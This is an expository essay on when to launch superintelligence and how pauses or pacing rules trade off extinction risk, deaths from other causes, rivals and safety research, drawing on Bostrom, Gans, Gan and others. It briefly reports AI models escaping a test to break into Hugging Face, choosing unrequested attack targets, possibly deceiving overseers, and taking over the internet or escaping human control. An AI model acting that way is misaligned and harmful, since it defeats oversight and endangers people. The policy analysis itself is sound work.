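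Bostrom thought that utilitarians with a "person-affecting" view should accept a modified version of this conclusion. On such a view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, and never existing harms nobody. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view that considers only people alive today, which changes the conclusion substantially.

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a century or so unless medicine improves dramatically. A superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. If everyone then had the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, people could expect to live about another 1,400 years. Without superintelligence, the average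 person has about 40 years left.

Suppose the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and a failed launch kills everyone immediately. If the chance of failure is x, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. That threshold depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the threshold at 33.3 percent if superintelligence gave people only 20 more years. The comparison behind the threshold is also artificial, because people could launch later, when the risk is lower.

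### Why people alive today might not want to wait

The earlier formula also applies to the choice of date if h is the chance that an average person dies in a given year, which is about 2.5 percent when people have 40 years left. If safety progress, g, is 10 percent a year, the threshold h / (g + h) is 20 percent. The transition risk in the example is 10 percent, which is below the threshold, so the best choice is not to wait. Bostrom's formula also counts the years that people live while they wait, which lowers the threshold to about 19 percent.

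If developers waited 23 years, about 44 percent of the people alive today would die before the launch. An average person's chance of living to see a successful launch would fall from 90 to 56 percent, while humanity's chance of surviving would rise from 90 to 96.7 percent. People who agree about the danger of AI could still disagree about this delay, depending on how they weigh these two chances.

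When the risk is higher, waiting can be worthwhile even for people who care only about their own lives. These are Bostrom's best delays for different starting risks and rates of safety progress:

| Risk of a launch today | 1% safety progress a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 6.8 months | 8.2 months |
| 20% | None | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
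| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 35.5 years | 15.9 years | 4.9 years | 2.0 years |

When AI safety progresses very slowly, waiting is often pointless because people would die of other causes before AI became much safer. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast. The longest delays are justified when the starting risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow.

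Bostrom then adds complications, most of which change the best wait by a few years. With a 50 percent starting risk and 10 percent progress, the best wait is 9.4 years. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before it, the wait grows to 11.3 years, because a very long life is worth less to them. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years. If people also value extra years less when they already have many, it rises to 8.4 years. The differences are much larger when progress is very slow.

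The best launch date also varies from person to person. Someone who expects to live five more years has a yearly death rate of about 20 percent, which puts the threshold in the simple formula at 67 percent. For a young adult with 60 years left, the threshold is about 14 percent. So if the transition risk were 20 percent, the young adult would want to wait a few years, while the person with five years left would want to launch immediately. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of justice do, would therefore tend to favour an earlier launch.

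Better medicine could justify a longer delay. If specialised AI tools helped cut the death rate by 90 percent, to 0.25 percent a year, the optimal delay in the simple formula would rise from zero to about 14 years. Bostrom similarly argues that an anti-ageing breakthrough could justify waiting 50 years for a safer launch. A pause that exempted medical AI would therefore be easier to accept, even for people who care only about their own survival. But new treatments need years of trials, and Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly.

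### Moving fast and pausing late

In the simple models, a year of waiting is equally useful at any time. Bostrom thinks a pause would achieve much more once developers have an AGI that is ready to use but not yet widely released. Researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing about it, and could use it to help with safety work. He assumes the risk would fall at a rate of 70 percent a year at first, then 25 percent for about a year, and eventually only 2 percent.

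Suppose the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready. Three months of progress at the fastest rate lowers it to about 15 percent, and another year in which it falls by a quarter lowers it to about 11 percent. If progress then slows to 5 percent a year, it is better to launch, because waiting another year would remove only about half a percentage point of risk while 2.5 percent of the population died of other causes. In Bostrom's model, the best pause is often between a few months and a few years, and it can be worth speeding up the earlier stages to reach this productive period sooner.

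A fixed pause can still be too long or too short, because nobody knows in advance how dangerous the system will be. In another version of the model, developers test the system every time safety work has reduced its risk by a fifth. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if decision-makers act on the results, and they may not if a rival is about to launch.

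Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its competitors, so it could not pause for long on its own. A longer pause would need cooperation between companies or governments. The main practical weakness of pausing late is that they might not be able to arrange this cooperation in the few weeks after someone builds the first AGI. Society might have to start building the institutions for a pause years earlier, while the models are still fairly safe and the rules look excessive.

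### Objections to counting only people alive today

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the 2026 paper for considering only people who already exist. Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that the far future matters enormously, but this paper leaves the far future out. Häggström also thinks the paper ignores what existing people want. Many of them care about future generations, and he guesses that an average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey evidence for this, but the paper's calculation does depend on people placing a high value on very long lives.

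Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A company that launches a superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone, so Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The consent objection is the best reply to the surgery analogy, because doctors may not operate on an unwilling patient even when the operation would probably extend the patient's life. But in a majority vote, healthy people could outvote the dying, who have the most to lose from waiting.

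Bostrom says that he has left the interests of future people for later work, and that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy. Häggström expects readers to ignore those qualifications, and accuses Bostrom of making a bold claim that he can retreat from to a modest one when challenged. The accusation has some force, because the abstract opens with the surgery comparison and only later mentions the restriction to existing people. A politician who remembers one sentence from it will remember the comparison.

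Another critic compared the 97 percent threshold with a deal in which a superintelligence would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 more years each. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than 40, so the simple calculation favours the deal. In Bostrom's paper, the risk figure can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Most people would find the deal monstrous, but a 97 percent chance that everyone dies seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about the future, because the survivors of the deal could have children.

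Bostrom replied that the threshold was meant to show only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery would leave its winners and losers with very unequal lives. These answers are reasonable, but in giving them he concedes that life expectancy alone can't settle the question. The lottery comparison also applies to the more careful models. With a 50 percent starting risk and safety progress of 5 percent a year, Bostrom's formula puts the launch after about nine years, when the chance that everyone will die is still 32 percent.

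Even a little concern for the future changes that result a lot. In the same example, life expectancy at the best launch date is about 774 years. If people were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine. The risk at launch would then be about 16 percent, half of what it was. Governments spend most of their money on people who are already alive, which somewhat supports Bostrom's approach. But the calculation for existing people gives such early dates only if they don't care at all whether humanity continues, and hardly anyone is that indifferent.

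### Pauses that do more harm than good

In practice nobody can simply choose the best launch date. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. One is that a pause could prolong dangers, from existing AI and from other sources, that more advanced AI might have reduced. This is close to the main argument against regulation. Another item on his list is that badly designed rules could slow useful applications without reducing the real risks.

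Some of the others concern AI development that continues despite the pause. It could move to less careful countries, or into military programmes if the rules exempt national security. Developers could also keep improving chips and algorithms during the pause, then make a sudden, more dangerous leap when it ends. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help.

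In the simple model with the original numbers, a well-run pause of five years would raise the chance of survival from 90 to 93.5 percent. If the pause instead let a less careful developer take the lead with a system that starts with a 15 percent risk, the chance after five years would be only 90.4 percent, even if safety research continued at the same rate. If that developer were more careless or did less safety research, the pause would lower the chance of survival.

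Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on his list, and not all of the items can happen together. A pause that nobody observes, for example, won't lead to a totalitarian system of enforcement. The list is a good reason to ask who would run a pause and how it would end, but it doesn't show that most pauses would fail.

Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using up its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries a greater risk of bureaucracy and of AI development moving into the military. An international ban could prevent companies from moving abroad, if inspectors could verify it, but it would be the hardest to lift. He sees some promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed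 period.

### When a delay becomes permanent

With the original numbers, any delay of up to about 105 years gives humanity a better chance of survival than launching at once. By then the transition risk is almost zero, but the accumulated background risk is as large as the risk of an immediate launch. Humanity's chance of surviving a 1,000-year wait is 37 percent, and its chance of surviving a 5,000-year wait is below 1 percent. In this model, a permanent ban therefore ends in catastrophe unless people find another way to reduce the background risk.

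Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year. If a society that banned advanced AI also got rid of nuclear weapons and controlled dangerous biology, it could last a very long time. But if the ban led to permanent stagnation, that would still be an existential catastrophe. A ban on superintelligence alone might not cause stagnation, since people could still achieve a great deal with narrower AI.

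Few people openly support a permanent ban, even among those who fear AI most. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone choosing it. People might keep putting off the launch, like a swimmer reluctant to get into cold water. Each new generation of leaders might also be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Competition would normally prevent this, so the danger is greatest when one government or international body controls the whole field.

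Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can make it not worth taking. In the original example, a 23-year pause gives a 96.7 percent chance of survival, compared with 90 percent for an immediate launch. If a permanent ban counts as a total loss, the pause is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 7 percent. If protective tools stay legal and halve the background risk, the limit rises to about 8 percent. If the rule slows safety research to 2 percent a year, the limit falls to about 2 percent, because the pause then improves the odds of survival very little.

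## Setting limits before the danger is known

These calculations depend on numbers nobody has measured, such as how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe and how much safer another year of research would make it. More capable models may provide better evidence, but if the danger is real, that evidence may arrive too late to act on. Governments therefore have to decide on limits while they are still largely guessing.

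### Precaution in both directions

The precautionary principle is the traditional rule for such decisions. Its weak form, which governments adopted for the environment in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the strong form, nobody may use a technology until its makers have shown that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute came close to the strong form in its open letter of March 2023, when it asked AI labs to pause for at least six months and develop rules that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

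The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because doing nothing is also risky. Blocking nuclear power plants, for example, prevents nuclear accidents but may keep coal plants running, and their smoke kills people every year. A rule against taking any serious risk would forbid both choices. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give an answer only when people ignore some of the risks.

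Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an overview of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, argues that regulation at least fails predictably, by preventing many good things along with the bad. Its main example is that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since it created its nuclear regulator in 1975. That overlooks the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but regulators do often err on the side of refusing approval.

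The same essay puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent. It puts the chance that a world without AI ends up dead or in steep decline within a century at more than 50 percent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people can recover from a decline, but someone who believes both has reason to fear both developing AI and going without it.

Sunstein accepted a narrower principle, that governments should avoid the worst outcome when nobody can assign a probability to a catastrophe. That doesn't settle this dispute, because the worst outcome is human extinction whether or not governments restrict AI. An AI could cause it, and so could a virus that a blocked AI tool would have stopped.

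### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Suppose a new model has an 80 percent chance of being safe, in which case it is worth 50 to society. Otherwise it does 100 of damage, and nobody can recall it after its release. Releasing it now is worth

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20

Suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is safe, but the delay would cut its benefit from 50 to 45. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 45 = 36, so the option to hold the model back is worth 16.

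Now suppose the model is also the only tool that could stop a certain epidemic, which would cause damage of 400. If the epidemic has a 5 percent chance of starting during the year of testing, withholding the model adds 20 in expected damage. That reduces the value of waiting to 16, so immediate release is better. Giving vetted vaccine researchers access to the model during the tests could avoid most of that loss while keeping most of the option value.

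A limit has this value only if officials can lift it and people can then make up for lost time. Astral Codex Ten reports Matthew Barnett's warning that some supposedly temporary moratoria became permanent, including the one on above-ground nuclear tests. Even a limit that officials lift promptly can do lasting damage. If a rule delays a pathogen monitor for three years and the engineers working on it find other jobs, lifting the rule the week an epidemic begins won't produce a monitor.

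### Learning by waiting or by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how quickly society should adopt a technology that might be dangerous. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may cause a disaster at an unknown date, after which some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

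Suppose people think there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming and that, if it is, it arrives at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten quiet years, they should put the chance at about 8 percent. A sector should switch when

yearly gain > P(disaster is coming) × yearly arrival rate × P(can't switch back) × loss from being stuck

With a yearly gain of 5, a 50 percent chance of being stuck and a loss of 800, the right side starts at 8, so the sector should wait. After ten years it has fallen to about 3.4, so the sector should switch. Sectors where a disaster would do less damage should go first. Adoption should therefore be gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up later.

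Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when the possible damage is large, a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. This is because a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong, and because its future benefits are so large that a short delay matters little. Companies adopt it too fast if they don't pay for all the damage. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector. If that is impractical, it could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

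In this model, AI doesn't protect anyone from other dangers. Adding that benefit would be a reason to allow protective uses early. The model also assumes that people survive the disaster and can respond to it, which they couldn't do after extinction. Its most important assumption is that people learn about the danger just by waiting, however little they use the technology.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite, that people discover harms only by using AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 a year, with a 30 percent chance that it also does 50 of damage a year. Adopting it everywhere loses 5 on average in the first year but reveals whether it is harmful. People stop using it if it is, so in the second year they have a 70 percent chance of gaining 10, which is worth 7 on average. The expected total is a gain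 of 2, so people should adopt AI at once even though they expect to lose at first.

If people can't stop, adopting AI everywhere loses an average of 5 in both years, and with these numbers they shouldn't adopt it at all. Gans shows that in other cases some early use is worthwhile even when it is irreversible, because people learn from it.

Gans was mostly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society can survive and correct. Society can reasonably learn from widespread use whether a chatbot gives bad advice, but it would be terrible to learn that way whether a model can help someone start a pandemic. Testing is a compromise, since a developer can learn from using a model before the public has it. But even testing needs limits, because the models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from such a test.

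### How much danger growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones asked how much danger people should accept for economic growth. In Jones's model, as Acemoglu and Lensman describe it, AI raises growth but has a small chance of causing extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

To see why in a simple case, suppose AI makes people 10 percent richer each year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone. Continuing is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times what they consume in a year. Suppose that ratio starts at six. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

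If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, the ratio reaches ten after 40 years. By then people are about 55 times richer, and they have accepted a 33 percent chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster, so that welfare approaches an upper limit, they should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. (The second case uses a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, a standard measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value.)

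People who agree about the danger could therefore want very different limits. The calculation also assumes that they know the yearly risk and can end it at any time by giving up AI. A regulator who doesn't know the risk can't use the calculation to choose a date in advance.

### An adaptive speed limit

A company may know much more about its technology than the regulator does. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both by waiting and by scaling up a technology, which it can't later scale down. The company is too eager to scale up, because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it takes an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company has learned or how eager it is.

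Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule has a better worst case than an adaptive speed limit. This rule caps how far the technology may advance in each period, and the regulator changes the cap as evidence comes in. For example, a regulator might let a company increase its training runs by half each quarter, then allow a doubling after good test results or no increase after bad ones. Other rules, such as taxes, might do better in some circumstances. Among the rules with an equally good worst case, the adaptive speed limit is the only one that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway through.

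If the company goes as fast as the limit allows, society gets the result the regulator planned for. If it goes slower, it does so in case bad news arrives. Society has at least as much to lose from bad news as the company does, so the company's caution helps everyone.

That reasoning fails when a company isn't eager enough to develop a tool. Companies may be slow to develop a pathogen monitor with no paying customers because nobody will fund the work, and a speed limit doesn't solve that problem. Governments would have to pay for such tools separately.

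### What a pause would do to safety research

Koh and Sanguanmoo note that going slowly also gives people time to make a technology safer. But AI safety research is the protective use of AI most vulnerable to a pause, because it needs the kind of models that a pause would delay. A hospital can keep using last year's model, but a researcher who wants to know whether the next model will deceive its users can't study it until someone trains it.

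Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) presents the best-known version of this argument. Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first attempt, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and try again. A pause in 2023 would have limited safety researchers to studying models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought already behaved well.

Belrose pointed to the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on. They mostly worked on theory and toy problems, and Belrose thought the results were of little use or even misleading. Later methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models safer and more useful. Belrose concluded that safety research might not flourish if capability research stopped.

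Belrose also feared that AI would leap forward suddenly if a government lifted a pause all at once, a danger that is also on Bostrom's list. If the computing power a given sum buys kept doubling every two and a half years, developers could buy 16 times as much for the same money after ten years. Another worry was that governments would require approval for safety research because it might make AI more capable.

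Some people in the 2023 debate replied that GPT-4's good behaviour proved little, because a model with different aims might still say what people want to hear while they have power over it. The comparison with the years before 2020 is also weaker than it looks, because researchers would still have had GPT-4 to study during a 2023 pause.

The main reply is that safety researchers need more time. Supporters of what Astral Codex Ten calls a "surgical pause" want to pause development just before AI becomes dangerous. Bostrom thinks a late pause achieves more for much the same reason. If a rival is two years behind, the pause could last slightly less than two years. But people may not recognise the right moment to pause or know how large the lead is.

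Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of both arguments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he agreed that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He compared studying the dangers of that year's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could therefore greatly reduce the risk.

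Belrose's premise that safety researchers need capable models can therefore support slowing down in 2026, as long as the researchers keep the models they already have. Limiting the training of new models now hinders their work less than it would have in 2023, but cutting off access to existing models, as the June export-control order briefly did for Anthropic's foreign staff, hinders it more.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

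In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately controlling how fast the most capable AI advances. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for doing this. About a week later, *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, set out four options for domestic rules.

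| Option | Example of the limit | Effect on safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Leaves it no computing power |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Guarantees it a share |
| Older models for AI research | Companies may use only models that are at least nine months old to help with AI research | Slows it, unless the rule exempts it |
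| Cap on risk | Each company may create less than a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors | Rewards work that lowers the risk soon |

The pause and the minimum shares would both keep existing models available to customers, so vaccine designers and network defenders could keep using them. But the simplest pause would stop safety research, the protective use that matters most to people who fear AI. The AI Futures Project would like to reserve computing power for this research during a pause, but doubts that a regulator could tell it apart from research that makes AI more capable.

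Its solution is to make companies publish the code and results. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then be paying to help its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group would start with a share of about 5 percent and raise it if the system worked.

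The AI Futures Project admits that its cap on risk is enormously high. American aviation rules allow less than a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, while this cap would allow each company a one in 100 chance per month of something far worse. The cap also depends on assessors' judgements, which companies would try to influence and a hostile government could abuse.

IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a rule that would apply only if automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk. Companies would then have incentives to shift resources out of that research and into either wider use of existing AI or work on safety and society's resilience. This could speed up protective applications while slowing the dangerous research.

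Amodei wants a slowdown for two reasons. AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and the models that attacked Hugging Face chose targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet. His plan starts with outside evaluators who have the same access as employees, a step Anthropic has committed to take alone. Democratic countries would then coordinate their companies, and finally try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

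On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation. It includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve future models. The rule is well targeted because the waiting period alone wouldn't stop a hospital or a security team from using the model for protective work on its first day.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He runs Anthropic, which would lose a great deal from a pause, though it has also agreed to try a 14-day waiting period on its own.

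The waiting period may not slow AI progress much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept the rule throughout. By December, the AI Futures Project no longer thought that pacing should be based on risk assessments at present, and preferred to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

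### How much delay a rival allows

If one country slows down for too long, another may build advanced AI first and take less care. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of the next one, and that the next one would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A slowdown in the United States would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal.

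According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the worry about China by saying that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. The United States also has ways to hold China back, such as chip controls.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Axios' *First look* reported in July on the group's larger plan, which would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified agreement between the two countries.

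Both sides want to slow down, but they disagree about how long it takes to make AI safe. If it takes a year or two of research, the American lead provides almost enough time. If it takes ten years, limits in one country can provide only a small part of that time.

### Gan's ceiling and deadline

The economist Li Gan used a 2026 model to examine whether a government can promise to keep the danger below a ceiling without falling behind a rival. The model follows a company that divides a growing stock of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. It covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control.

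The danger at any moment is

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the danger of operating an existing AI model, and step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger one. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both. A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues because the existing model is still running. State hazard is therefore different from background risk, which Gan's model leaves out.

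The government sets a ceiling of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. It also requires each stage of development to arrive no more than 12 months late, because a rival could overtake if the delay were longer. Development can therefore take at most 30 months.

Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the three companies' combined ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it almost six times to reach the ceiling. Gan's estimate of safety research productivity implies that each halving takes at least 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan estimates, no rule can both keep the hazard under the ceiling and meet the 30-month deadline.

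In Gan's solution, "learn-then-replay", the company puts all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then repeat the full-speed development path using one eighth of its computing power instead of one half, and put the rest into safety. The company reaches each stage exactly a year late, just within the deadline. This works as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan estimates.

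| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As estimated | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 69% of the estimate | 8% | 13% |
| Same policy | As estimated | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then serve some customers | As estimated | 8% | 4.1% |

Better evidence about safety research would therefore let the government protect people while giving up far fewer services. If it knew that Gan's estimate was right, it could get the risk down to 8 percent by giving up less than a third of the services it would otherwise have to.

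The model can also be used to test Belrose's argument that research on weak models is wasted. Gan considers a 12-month pause in which capability research stops and its computing power goes to safety. If knowledge from early models remains useful, starting at once is best and leaves a 15 percent risk. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn at the start is obsolete by then, the best pause starts after about nine months and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for starting at once. In that example, pausing at all matters far more than waiting for better models.

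Under this rule, customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, so vaccine designers and security teams would lose the company's AI along with everyone else. That makes it one of the broadest rules anyone has proposed, judged by what it blocks. The loss comes to only 13 percent of services because AI provides most of its value in the later years.

Regulation that blocks tools for preventing catastrophes could still reduce existential risk. Suppose losing those tools doubled a background risk of 0.1 percent a year. Over 30 months, that would add about 0.25 percentage points, far less than the model's drop in risk from 75 to 8 percent. Even if the risk at full speed were only 5 percent, scaling down the model's hazards to match would leave about 0.3 percent under the same policy, a reduction of 4.7 points.

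These results depend on safety research being productive, which nobody has measured. Gan infers its productivity from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could cut the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan treats this cut as the effect of a 12-month pause, which implies that each month of research at the usual effort removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. The 75 percent, the 18 months and the 12-month deadline also come from the group's judgements. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are much lower, between 5 and 10 percent.

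If safety research achieves nothing, some slowdowns raise the chance of catastrophe because people spend longer operating dangerous models. In that case, Gan's version of the minimum shares raises it by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule requiring companies to use older models for AI research raises it by 16.8. The calculation also assumes that the company obeys, that the rival doesn't react and that the danger ends once development is complete.

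A government could also increase safety research without delaying AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, considers taking the extra computing power only from customers, so a rival gains no time. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller to begin with. This protects much less than learn-then-replay does, but most customers could keep working. The government could also require the company to serve hospitals, vaccine designers and network defenders first, so that the shortage fell on less important uses.
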